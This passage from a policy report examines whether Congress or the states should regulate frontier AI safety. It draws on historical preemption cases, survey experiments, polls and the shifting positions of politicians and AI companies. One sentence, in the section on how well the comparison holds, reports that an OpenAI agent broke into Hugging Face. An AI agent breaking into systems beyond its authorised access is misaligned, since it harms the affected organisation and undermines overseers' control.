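| Uncontrolled | 8.7 / 8.7 | 90 / 90 | 3.4 / 3.4 |
| 1970 | 4.1 / 2.2 | 34 / 23 | none / none |
| 1977 | 1.5 / 0.41 | 15 / 9 | 2.0 / 1.5 |
| 1982 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 3.4 / 7 | 1.0 / 0.4 |

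California usually set stricter limits first. The federal government took three years to match California's 1977 limit on hydrocarbons and twelve to match its 1982 limit on nitrogen oxides. But the federal limit on carbon monoxide was stricter than California's throughout the 1980s. Congress had accepted in 1977 that controlling one pollutant tightly can make another harder to control, so it required California's standards to be at least as protective as the federal ones overall, rather than for each pollutant. A federal floor for AI could apply the same test to a state that requires broader but less frequent audits than the federal government does.

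The risk fell sharply under both governments. By 1981, the federal limits allowed a new car to emit less than a twentieth as much hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide as an uncontrolled one. In 1970, Congress had also tried to overtake California by ordering a 90% cut by the 1975 and 1976 models. But the government weakened that requirement by repeatedly postponing it, and the federal limits did not fall that far until 1980 and 1981.

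Waivers could be slow too. California requested one for its rules on onboard diagnostic systems in August 1990, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved it in October 1996, after the rules had officially taken effect. A similar delay for AI would span many generations of models.

California had received more than 100 waivers by 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), but the arrangement is now in doubt. In February 2025, the EPA reclassified three waivers as "rules", which let Congress repeal them through a fast-track procedure that June (*California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*, 2026). California thereby lost the authority to ban new gasoline cars after 2035. The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026. A judge blocked that move on 2 September (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send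 California vehicle emissions rules*). Senior Republican senators have since asked an appeals court to overturn the ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

Carmakers lobbied for the 2025 repeal because they disliked what California required. The division of authority had lasted for more than fifty years, but it came under attack once California used its share to demand electric cars. Supporters of an AI bill that preserves state authority can probably expect a similar attack if a state later passes a law much stricter than SB 53.

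### Nuclear power

Congress decided who would regulate nuclear safety before a commercial industry existed. Nuclear technology was a federal monopoly until 1954, when Congress let private companies build reactors under federal licences. States kept their usual powers over electricity companies, such as deciding whether a new plant was needed and what customers should pay.

In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. Two utilities sued, and in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban. It held that the federal government controls the whole field of nuclear safety, so a state may not block reactors because it considers them dangerous, but it may block them for economic reasons. California had defended its ban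 on economic grounds, arguing that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, which would make its electricity expensive and unreliable.

The utilities pointed out that California's ban came from a ballot measure written with safety in mind. The Court declined to investigate the state's real motive, so the same ban could be legal or illegal depending on the reason a legislature gave for it.

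Something similar could happen with AI. If Congress took sole charge of frontier safety, a state worried about catastrophe might still refuse land or electricity for data centres and say it was protecting customers from higher bills. Exclusive federal authority over safety would not guarantee developers the same conditions everywhere, and it would give states a reason to be less candid about their aims.

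The ban's effect on the industry is hard to isolate. *States in Energy Regulation* (1983) cites a New York Times headline from the week after the ruling, "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban". The utilities had told the Court that they would not try to build in California again unless most of the state's certification system was also struck down, so the ban was not the only obstacle.

Congress also changed the regulator without moving authority between levels of government. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A reactor accident in Idaho killed people in 1961, and a reactor in Michigan partly melted down in 1966. Fu and Phillips-Robins link such accidents to Congress's 1974 decision to create a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commerce Department, where several AI bills would put the regulator, also has the job of promoting American business,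 so deciding who should set AI standards may involve more than choosing between federal and state government.

### Two laws on food labels

In the late 1980s many states were considering bills on nutrition labels, and food manufacturers asked Congress to override them. The George H. W. Bush administration doubted the need for this, and state leaders feared weak federal rules that nobody would enforce. Members of Congress then wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that the administration then came to support a uniform standard. The two questions were settled together, because agreement on who should decide depended on how strict the rules would be.

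Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified (GM) food had the opposite outcome. It took effect on 1 July 2016 and required a plain statement on the package. Four weeks later President Obama signed a federal law that displaced it immediately. Companies could now use text, a symbol or an electronic code, according to VTDigger's *Obama signs into law new federal food labeling requirements* (2016). Shoppers needed a smartphone and a signal to read the code. Arnold & Porter's *Vermont GMO Labeling Law Preempted, Only Two Weeks After Going Into Effect* (2016) reports that the House passed the bill by 306 votes to 117, so preemption in exchange for a weak rule can win large majorities.

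Vermont's law was in effect for four weeks. Daloz (2015), defending it in testimony to the House, had argued that states develop and test policies that the country later adopts, if the policies get time to mature.

The federal replacement took much longer to arrive. The Agriculture Department had two years to write its rule. *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand* gives the implementation date as 1 January 2020, but compliance stayed voluntary until the start of 2022. For more than five years, neither Vermont's law nor the new federal one required companies to label GM food. Congress could have avoided the gap by leaving Vermont's law in force until the federal rule was ready. The same precaution would be sensible in an AI bill that gives an agency months or years to write its standards.

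Courts later moved the federal rule closer to Vermont's. In October 2025 an appeals court rejected the exemption for highly refined foods in which tests cannot detect modified material, and told a lower court to strike down the options to disclose only by QR code or text message. Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025) notes that the old rule would stay in force in the meantime.

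Replacing Vermont's labeling rule with a weaker one probably had little effect on anyone's safety. There is no scientific evidence that GM food harms health, and in *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, labels made no significant difference to which foods students said they would choose. The case shows how Congress can weaken a standard, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what happens when the risk is real.

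### Airlines and electricity

Congress created a federal aviation agency in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft, which followed separate flight rules. Twenty years later, Congress removed much of the federal control over fares and routes because it expected competition to serve passengers better. It also barred states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services".

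Airline deregulation is the best precedent for a moratorium on state AI laws, but it was much narrower. Bullock lists state laws that survived, including those on airlines' liability for damaged luggage, the land around airports and airport security staff. Congress also did not deregulate safety, so the case offers little guidance on leaving a dangerous technology without rules.

Changes in technology affected which level of government could regulate electricity. Early power stations used direct current and had to be within a few miles of their customers, so cities could regulate them. Alternating current let companies send power much farther, and states began to take over from cities in 1907. Then courts ruled that states could not regulate sales of electricity across state lines. In the Federal Power Act of 1935, Congress gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission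 and wholesale sales, and left retail sales to the states.

By then, homes had been using electricity for about fifty years, and more than half of American homes had it. The Act mainly decided who would regulate the interstate trade, and the commission later worked out much of the detail.

### What Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude

Fu and Phillips-Robins draw five main lessons from this history.

- Congress usually replaces the state laws it displaces. Working out the federal rule also helps it see which state laws need to go.
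- It is most likely to act when an industry fears many state rules more than one federal rule, and can make a deal with people who want regulation. The best moment is after state laws have begun to conflict but before they have become entrenched.
- Differences between state laws are not enough to justify preemption. The industry also needs a national market in which uniformity is worth more than local choice.
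- Congress rarely takes over a whole policy area.
- It does not have to settle the division of authority in one go.

The lesson about replacement needs a qualification, since Vermont's shoppers waited years for a replacement. The lesson about timing fits cars and nutrition labels well, but it fits GM food less well because only Vermont had a labelling law in force. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states passed similar ones.

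Their account of state AI law needs more updating, because they published it in September 2025. They found that most of the 107 AI laws states passed in 2024 covered particular uses, such as fake sexual images and political advertising. Colorado was the only state with broad duties for developers, and three other states were still debating bills on the most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on those models, and Colorado has replaced its broad law with a lighter one.

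By their reasoning, the case for a federal frontier standard is stronger than it was, because several states now regulate the same few companies and Illinois has gone beyond transparency by requiring audits. The case for displacing the state laws has strengthened less, because the three laws overlap far more than they conflict and Colorado's retreat removed the best example of an outlier. They think Congress should override an outlier only if its rule is flawed and likely to become the national standard in practice, and no current frontier law clearly meets both conditions.

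The three main federal bills of December 2026 depart from the usual bargain because they would add federal duties without giving companies a single set of rules. The 1965 car law also created federal standards without expressly banning state ones, but Congress added a ban two years later, when more states were preparing their own rules. Congress could likewise pass an AI law that lets states set stricter rules, then amend it to ban them.

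### Dividing authority step by step

Bullock goes further than Fu and Phillips-Robins, arguing that nobody can work out in advance how to divide authority over a new technology, because the right division depends on problems that have not appeared yet. A few years after the invention of the aeroplane, nobody could have said which government should control airport noise, since modern airports did not exist. He writes that if Congress had imposed something like the AI moratorium on electricity in its early days, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

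He therefore wants Congress to wait until it knows what it is displacing, preempt narrow categories of state law, and revisit the issue later. He admits that some bad state laws would take effect in the meantime, that early rules can lock an industry into a poor path, and that a polarised Congress may struggle to revisit it. He answers that bad state laws strengthen the case for preemption. Colorado's original AI law won support for a federal override before it had taken effect.

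Nuclear power fits his argument less well than he suggests. In 1983 the Supreme Court found that, despite several amendments, Congress had kept the basic division it made in 1954, which left safety to the federal government and economics to the states. That division may have lasted because it was based on broad purposes, which change less than machines do. The federal government had also owned nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies built frontier AI. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would add that a division can last without being a good one.

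So the evidence supports a weaker version of Bullock's claim. Congress should be wary of settling the details early, especially for uses of AI that barely exist yet. That doesn't mean Congress must wait to put somebody in charge of catastrophic risk, which people have already identified and which is much the same for every state.

### How well the comparison holds

Researchers tend to study cases where Congress acted, because those cases produced a law to examine, and this makes Congress look more responsive than it is. Fu and Phillips-Robins infer from the Vermont case that Congress is well equipped to step in quickly when a state goes too far. But twenty states now have comprehensive privacy laws, and Congress still has not passed a national one. A fair estimate of how often Congress acts in time would have to include the subjects it never acted on.

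Nobody knows what would have happened if authority had been divided differently. California's limits on car emissions usually came before similar federal ones, which suggests that a state with its own authority makes the national standard stricter. Yet cheaper pollution controls would have made it easier for both governments to tighten their limits, and Congress tried to move ahead in 1970 without waiting for California. The order of events makes California's influence likely but doesn't show how large it was.

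The most serious difference is that earlier regulators could learn from disasters. Aircraft collided, reactors failed and medical devices injured patients, and Congress changed the law afterwards. The country survived these accidents and had time to respond. Regulators will learn from some AI incidents too. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face has already led one congressman to seek stricter wording. But a catastrophe that killed most people could leave nobody to revise the law, and even a million deaths would be far too many to accept in order to learn that the wrong agency was in charge.

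The break-even test gives a rough idea of when patience is too expensive. Suppose that Congress spends three years working out who should regulate frontier models, and that a $30 billion standard could have applied throughout. Waiting saves $90 billion. If the standard would have cut the yearly probability of extinction by 40 in a million, three years without it cost about $530 billion in expected American lives, at $13 million each. If it would have cut the probability by only 1 in a million, they cost about $13 billion, and waiting was the better choice. (The risk figures are invented.)

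Congress can avoid much of this loss by adopting a standard now and revising the division of authority later, as it did with cars. Leaving the states free to act also provides some protection while Congress decides. The car precedent is less reassuring about speed, because California set its exhaust limits in 1964 and Congress did not let other states copy them until 1977, a delay the country could tolerate with smog.

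## Survey experiments and polls on whether voters separate the questions

Congress set a standard for car emissions first and divided authority later. Members who want to do the same for AI will find it easier if voters' views on who should regulate AI don't depend on how strict they expect the rules to be. Political scientists have studied similar choices with survey experiments, in which they randomly vary one feature of a policy to see whether support changes. The three experiments below don't cover AI. Several ordinary polls do, but polls are weaker evidence about causes.

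### Three experiments

In 1994 Oregon became the first American state to let terminally ill patients get a prescription to end their lives, and members of Congress repeatedly tried to override the law. In *Do Citizens Care about Federalism?*, Kam and Mikos (2007) used this dispute to test the common assumption that citizens support any law that gives them the policy they like, whichever government passes it. They asked a nationally representative sample about a federal ban on assisted suicide. When political leaders urged people to consider the states' role, trust in state governments and belief in federalism made them less willing to support the ban. In *The Populist Safeguards of Federalism*, Mikos argues more generally that legal scholars are wrong to expect public pressure on Congress to destroy the states' authority.

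Nicholas Jacobs found much less concern about the level of government. Jacobs (2016), in *Thinking Federally*, told different groups that the same policy was being proposed by different levels of government, and the level made no difference in most policy areas. It did matter for education and policing, but how it mattered depended heavily on people's party. Jacobs (2017), in *An Experimental Test of How Americans Think about Federalism*, reports that in eight of nine areas, people's views on whether government should act at all outweighed any concern about which government acted. Most people ignored the division of power even when he asked them to compare two levels directly.

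*Federalism and citizen preferences* (Schnabel, Souris and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test, run in Germany, where the states (Länder) share power with the federal government. In September 2024, the researchers showed each of 1,893 people six short descriptions of policies on education, housing and infrastructure. The descriptions varied at random in which government adopted the policy, which one paid for it, whether it would solve the problem, and how it would affect differences between regions. People rated their support from 0 to 10, which produced 10,511 ratings.

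Which government adopted the policy made no statistically significant difference. Federal funding raised the average rating by 0.5 points, perhaps because people would rather share the cost with the whole country. Effectiveness mattered by far the most. The researchers had expected people to prefer federal adoption, because Germans in an earlier survey wanted the federal government to decide 17 of 20 issues. They now suspect that people in such surveys assume federal policies work better or treat everyone more equally. People who already know how well a policy will work don't need to guess based on which government adopts it.

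### Why the results differ

Kam and Mikos gave people a harder choice, because Oregon already had a law that a federal ban would have overridden. In the other two experiments, a policy came from one level of government or the other.

Prompting also matters. Kam and Mikos found their effect when political leaders appealed to federalism. Jacobs found that people rarely think about federalism unprompted. His results are closer to theirs than they look, because he also concluded that opinion is "highly malleable" and that leaders can use federalism to win support for a policy.

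The German result also averages over everyone, whereas Kam and Mikos were interested in people who trusted their states or valued federalism. If a third of people rated a policy one point higher because it was federal and another third rated it one point lower, the average effect would be zero even though most people cared. Schnabel and colleagues did not look for such groups. They expect stronger preferences in federations with strong regional identities, such as Canada and Belgium.

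The fight over state AI laws is more like the Oregon case, because Congress might displace laws in several states and politicians on both sides talk about states' rights. A question about whether developers should have to test their models, with no existing law at stake, is more like the German experiment.

Caring about which government decides is different from mixing the two questions together. An experiment could distinguish them by describing an AI law that is either state or federal, at random, and either light or strict, also at random. Average support would then be

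support = a + b × federal + c × strict + d × (federal × strict)

where "federal" is 1 for a federal law and 0 for a state law, and "strict" is 1 for a strict law and 0 for a light one. People can have strong views on both questions, so b and c can both be large. The questions are separate, at least for the average voter, if d is zero. Suppose that making a state law strict adds 20 points of support. If the same change also adds 20 points to a federal law, d is zero. If it adds 35 points, people want strictness more from Congress than from the states, and a legislator can't judge how popular a strict standard would be without knowing who would set it.

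Schnabel and colleagues ran several similar tests using effectiveness instead of strictness. The only statistically significant effect was that people preferred adoption by their own state when they knew the policy would work. This effect was very small, and one such result could easily arise by chance among so many tests.

### What Americans believe about federalism

Americans like the idea of stronger states, but not for everything. In *Federalism Part 2*, Goldberg, Owens and Woodworth (2026) surveyed 1,059 adults in May 2026 for an institute at Florida State University. They adapted ten questions that political scientists Hunter Rendleman and Jon Rogowski designed to measure lasting beliefs about state power rather than approval of whoever currently governs. Among respondents, 74% thought states should take more responsibility for problems within their borders, and 63% thought states act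 faster than the national government, but only 19% would limit the national government to military affairs.

The answers varied much more by subject than by ideology. For foreign affairs, 83% wanted the national government to have the main responsibility for policy, while 72% chose state or local government for law enforcement. The national government was also the most common choice for the environment (52%) and health (50%). People who favoured state power in general were less likely to choose the national government in all nine areas except foreign affairs.

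AI was not among the nine. By analogy, people would probably see AI-enabled weapons as a national matter and AI in schools as a local one, which is roughly how Oates's theory would divide responsibility. A poll that asks who should regulate "AI" combines both subjects, so respondents may have different ones in mind.

Party politics has a smaller effect. Goldberg and colleagues combined surveys from 1987 to 2026, many of them by the Pew Research Center, that asked whether the national government should run only what lower levels cannot. Members of each party were about three percentage points more likely to agree when the other party held the White House. Other researchers who used Pew's data found that Democrats' support for decentralization rises when Republicans control Washington, but Republicans' support barely changes.

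People also judge state governments partly by who runs them. On a five-point scale of how well states perform compared with the national government, Democrats gave an average of 3.74 in strongly Democratic states and 3.44 in strongly Republican ones. Republicans gave an average of 3.21 in strongly Democratic states and 3.76 in strongly Republican ones. So some people who say states should decide probably mean that their own state would decide the way they like. This would make the political claim harder to defend, but the effects look too small to explain most of what people say.

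### Polls that ask the two questions apart

In early 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens both questions. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much. When asked who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose state governments and 33% were not sure.

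Only 1% were unsure how much regulation AI needs, while a third had no view on who should write the rules. At least 17% must have wanted both more regulation and federal leadership, since the two shares, 65% and 52%, add up to 117%. The overlap is probably much larger, but the published tables break down each answer by party, not by the answer to the other question.

Although a Republican was president, 57% of Democrats wanted the federal government to lead, compared with 48% of Republicans, which doesn't fit the idea that people simply want their own side to decide. In each party, 15% wanted the states to lead. The parties differed more on the amount of regulation, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying the government had done too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes AI as less polarized than the other issues in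 the survey, so these patterns may not last once the parties take clearer sides.

Fox News has paid for two polls that separate the questions, each of about 1,000 registered voters. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 about 80% preferred careful development and about 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. They divided almost evenly on who should oversee AI. In May 2026 the pollsters asked how much responsibility each body should have instead of making people choose one. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51% wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility and 39% said the same of the states. Annenberg's 15% for the states is therefore the share of Americans who want the states to lead, not the share who want them to have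 a substantial role.

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 through opt-in online panels. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives respondents three options for the states, including one that depends on what Congress does.

| Poll | Who ran or paid for it | How strict | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara, December 2025 | Fox News | Careful 80%, rapid 20% | Industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
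| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March 2026 | University centre | Too little regulation 65%, too much 8% | Federal lead 52%, state lead 15%, not sure 33% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Fox News | Protect the public 80%, promote innovation 19% | Great deal of responsibility: industry 54%, federal 51%, states 39% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The institute itself | Mandatory standards 78%, no regulation 8% | States act until Congress does 50%, states set their own rules 20%, no state rules 16% |

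Polls get similar answers about how strict the rules should be, even though they ask different questions. Answers about who should make the rules depend heavily on the choices offered. In December, Congress and the president together got 35%, only nine points more than the states, whereas the federal government led by 37 points in Annenberg's poll. Annenberg did not offer the technology industry as a choice, so people who would have chosen it had to pick a government or say they were unsure.

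In the May poll, the two questions also divided the public along different lines. Views on the trade-off between protection and innovation varied widely by age, with 66% of voters under 30 putting protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. They varied little by party, with Democrats at 83% and Republicans at 77%. When Fox's pollsters asked whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries or act alone, about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and about six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. Age mattered much less on that question. If people chose a rule-maker just to get their preferred level of strictness, the same groups would probably disagree on both questions.

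Wording may explain part of the party gap over international rules. When the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with allies on standards, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were in favour. Republicans may well be more willing to work with allies than with "other countries", a group that includes China.

### Polls on blocking state laws

In November 2025, while Republican lawmakers were considering another attempt at preemption, several organisations polled voters directly about it. The best-known poll was commissioned from the polling company YouGov by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that argued against preemption. *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports that 57% of voters were opposed, 19% were in favour, and the rest were unsure.

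The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* asked about adding a provision to block state AI regulation to a military spending bill. Someone who thinks AI policy doesn't belong in a military bill could oppose this without minding preemption itself. *Poll* also claims majority opposition across the parties, but only a plurality of Trump voters (43%) were opposed, with 25% in favour and 32% unsure.

On 26 November YouGov asked 14,928 adults a plainer question that did not mention Congress or a military bill. The five possible answers in YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025) drew 14%, 20%, 17%, 19% and 30%. No two of these add up to more than half, so neither supporters nor opponents can have had a majority. The mention of the military bill in the earlier poll may explain much of the difference, though the institute also surveyed voters rather than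 all adults.

Advocacy groups paid for other polls. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, hired the pollster Echelon Insights during the fight over the 2025 moratorium. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* quotes the pollster's co-founder, who attributed the opposition to fear of what AI-generated content might do to children and dislike of federal officials telling states what to do. The first reason concerns what the standards should be and the second concerns who should set them, but a question about the moratorium alone cannot measure how much each contributed.

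### Why a federal floor fits both sets of answers

Annenberg found that 52% wanted the federal government to lead, while the Institute for Family Studies found that 57% opposed blocking the states. A federal floor would satisfy both majorities, since Congress would lead without blocking the states. If both figures held for the same 100 people, at least 9 must hold both views, because the two figures add up to 109.

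The AI Policy Institute's poll does not show that most people want a floor. The most popular answer, chosen by 50%, was that states should regulate until Congress passes federal legislation. That answer seems to allow Congress to displace state laws once it has its own rules, so it fits matched preemption at least as well as a floor. Another 20% would let states set their own rules without that condition, and 16% would bar state rules immediately. So 70% wanted states to have authority for now, but as many as 66% (the 50% plus the 16%) might accept losing the state laws later.

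The institute's report calls preemption of state AI laws the "weakest-performing proposal" in the poll. That proposal was an immediate ban on state rules, much like the 2025 moratorium, rather than preemption combined with federal duties, as in the June 2026 draft. The institute also didn't ask how strict federal legislation would have to be before it overrode state laws, which is the main issue safety advocates and companies are bargaining over.

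### Questions that join the two

A question about blocking states usually leaves out what would replace the state laws. Suppose that, out of 100 voters, 55 want one strict national standard in place of state laws, 25 want states to remain free to regulate, and 20 want light rules everywhere. (These numbers are invented.)

| Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Should Congress block states from regulating AI, with no federal rules? | 20 | 80 |
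| Should Congress replace state AI laws with one strict national standard? | 55 | 45 |
| Should Congress replace state AI laws with one light national standard? | 20 | 80 |

All three proposals take authority away from the states. Opponents of preemption could cite the first result and supporters could cite the second, and both would be describing the same electorate accurately. The results differ because 55 people would give up state laws only for a strict federal standard.

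The AI Policy Institute found that support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative. Support was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when it was data centres with safety and security rules. Likewise, 63% preferred a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, but only 21% preferred that ban to mandatory standards. People seem to have objected to the lack of rules more than they wanted a ban, which could also explain some of the opposition to blocking state AI laws.

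In a September 2025 poll, the Institute for Family Studies asked voters whether Congress should prioritize making chatbots safer for children or advancing and subsidizing the AI industry, for example through preemption. Voters chose child safety by 9 to 1. But someone could want both safe chatbots and a single national rule, and many people who dislike subsidies have no view on preemption.

A poll question can also name a bill's supporters. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group that led a campaign against preemption, told Democrats that Donald Trump and some Republicans were the bill's main proponents, then asked whether Democratic leaders should support it. The group reported that only 15% said yes. This result is useful to a Democratic politician deciding how to vote, but it is weak evidence of which level of government Democrats think should regulate AI.

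Surveys by advocacy groups have some value. The AI Policy Institute publishes the full wording of its questions, and its finding that people want mandatory standards agrees with the polls by Fox and Annenberg. Results deserve more weight when pollsters with different interests have reproduced them, as several have on how strict standards should be. On preemption, results range from 3-to-1 opposition to no majority on either side.

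### How much people would give up for safety

Polls from the autumn of 2026 found continuing worry about AI. The Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago surveyed 2,140 adults in late September for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

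In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was a highly important goal for the government, and about half said the same of promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But the pollsters asked about each goal separately, so people didn't have to choose between them.

Many of the same people distrust the politicians who would have to act. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job. People can therefore want stricter rules without much confidence in the government that would write them, which may be one reason so many are unsure who should lead.

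Earlier polls did make people choose. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American competitiveness in AI and other technologies, surveyed Americans in 2025. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. This result is more persuasive because the think tank has no obvious reason to want it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a survey of 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, found that people still favoured safety rules when the question raised the possibility of losing America's lead.

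The Gallup question comes close to the trade-off behind the break-even test, and people could answer it without choosing between state and federal rules. But "more slowly" could mean a month or a decade, so the 80% who support the principle could have very different views on a 60-day wait and a ten-year pause. The question also doesn't mention that people might die waiting for a cure.

A pollster could learn more by varying the size of the tradeoff between groups. One group could hear that a safety rule would delay new AI medicines by four months, and another that it would delay them by four years. Or the pollster could use the earlier example of a $30 billion standard and ask one group whether they would pay $88 a year for it, and other groups whether they would pay $20 or $500. The drop in support as the delay or payment grows would show roughly how strict a standard the public would accept.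 It would not show how much danger the standard removes, which most people have no way of knowing and AI researchers disagree about.

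## Positions taken by politicians, companies and advocates over time

Politicians, companies and advocates leave a public record of their views on who should set AI safety standards and what the standards should be. Someone who argues on principle that the states, or Congress, should regulate AI ought to keep that view when the rules they expect from each government change. Those expectations changed several times in 2026, so the record allows a rough test of whether people kept their views. Research on Congress gives some reason to think that many will have changed them.

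### Party and state authority in Congress

When Congress gives the states a job, it can't be sure how they will do it. Economists call this adverse selection, the problem of choosing an agent whose aims are partly hidden. Congress can infer something about a state's aims from the party that runs it. Krause and Bowman (2005), in *Adverse Selection, Political Parties, and Policy Delegation in the American Federal System*, tested whether Congress does this, using data on 459 federal laws from 1947 to 1998. They found that party control of state governments helped explain how Congress divided authority, even though Congress had the formal power to decide alone.

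Pamela McCann looked at individual members of Congress in a book on 199 major laws passed from 1973 to 2010. According to *When and why Congress chooses to delegate federal policy* (Kredell, 2017), members of both parties preferred to give work to the states when they shared a party with their governor but not with the president, and to centralize when the opposite was true.

That rule fits several people in the AI debate. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from a state with a Democratic governor, should want the federal government to decide while a Republican is president, and he does. Adam Schiff and Sara Jacobs, Democrats from the same state, should want to protect state authority, and the bills they back leave stronger state laws in place. Republicans from Republican-run states have no clear partisan reason to prefer either level, and they have split. Ted Cruz of Texas led the Senate push for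 the moratorium. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Semafor in December 2025 that a moratorium would be a mistake and that a national standard should be a floor.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, fits less well. Her state has a Democratic governor, yet in June 2026 she accepted a three-year bar on state laws. A few well-known politicians are also a poor sample, and McCann studied who carries out federal policy, not whether states may write their own.

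SoRelle and Walker (2017), in *Both Democrats and Republicans care about 'states' rights'*, examined every federal law from 1990 to 2012 that limited state power through preemption. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush each signed 64 of them. When Democrats controlled the House, 57% of these laws were floors, compared with 33% when Republicans did. In public health and consumer safety, the shares were 75% and 36%.

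SoRelle and Walker conclude that neither party has a principled position on states' rights. That seems right about who should set standards, but the same figures suggest that both parties have fairly steady views on what the standards should be. A federal floor raises standards in lax states, and a federal ceiling lowers them in strict ones. Democrats mostly used federal power to get more regulation, and Republicans used it to get less.

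Bulman-Pozen (2014) argues that the party out of power in Washington uses the states it controls to oppose the federal government. Consistent with this, California, New York and Illinois, all run by Democrats, passed their frontier AI laws while Republicans held the presidency and Congress. But SB 1047 fits this explanation poorly, because California's legislature passed it under a Democratic president, and eight Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Newsom to veto it.

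### Eight records

| Who | Who should decide | What the rules should require |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024–25: the federal government alone. 2026: matching state laws, then a federal law based on them | 2023: licences for powerful models. 2025: voluntary data sharing. 2026: roughly what the state laws require |
| Anthropic | 2025: backed California's law. June 2026: Congress should not block state laws without a rigorous law of its own | 2026: independent safety tests, and stricter state laws |
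| Scott Wiener | 2024: California, while Congress does nothing. 2025: ideally Congress. 2026: Congress, but not exclusively | 2024: tests and liability. 2025: disclosure. 2026: minimum safety standards with outside checks |
| Jay Obernolte | 2025: a moratorium on state laws. 2026: uniform national rules | 2025: no new federal duties in exchange. 2026: audits, incident reports and a power to stop dangerous models |
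| Lori Trahan | June 2026: a three-year bar on state laws. July: a narrower one. December: none | 2026: audits and incident reports, and from July a power to stop dangerous models |
| Marsha Blackburn | 2025: opposed the moratorium. 2026: a federal law that displaces conflicting state laws | 2026: protections for children, creators and communities |
| David Sacks | March 2026: broad preemption of state laws | March 2026: very little federal policy |
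| Center for Data Innovation | November 2025: Congress, even before it writes AI rules | Mostly existing law. A federal standard might or might not be stronger than state ones |

OpenAI has changed its position on what the standards should be the most. CSIS says the company once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. By March 2025, it wanted relief from 781 state bills and offered to voluntarily share data with the federal government in return, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). It also told Newsom that AI labs should face only federal standards, according to All Global News' *Scott Wiener on AI Dangers & Big Tech Transparency*.

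In 2026 OpenAI changed its approach to the states. Its lobbyist Chris Lehane was by then promoting matching bills in several of them, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico. This is hard to reconcile with one of the arguments in OpenAI's 2024 letter about SB 1047. If weapons risks belong to the federal government because they concern national security, fifty identical state laws are as much of an intrusion as one. The change is consistent with the letter's other argument, against a patchwork of state laws, and OpenAI seems to have wanted a single set of rules all along.

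Anthropic has been more willing to let rules differ between states. It was the only leading lab to back SB 53, and Shopifreaks reports that it later endorsed progressively stricter bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. On 10 June 2026, it urged Congress not to block state laws unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Its position on who should set the standards therefore openly depends on what the standards would be.

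Anthropic has been less consistent about what the standards should require. If Hashim is right about how weak its leaked federal draft was, the company was asking less of Congress in October than it had asked of the states in July. It may have thought a modest bill was most likely to pass, or it may have found strict rules easier to support in Massachusetts than in a law that would bind it everywhere. Amodei's November proposal, which included a waiting period, went well beyond what any state requires.

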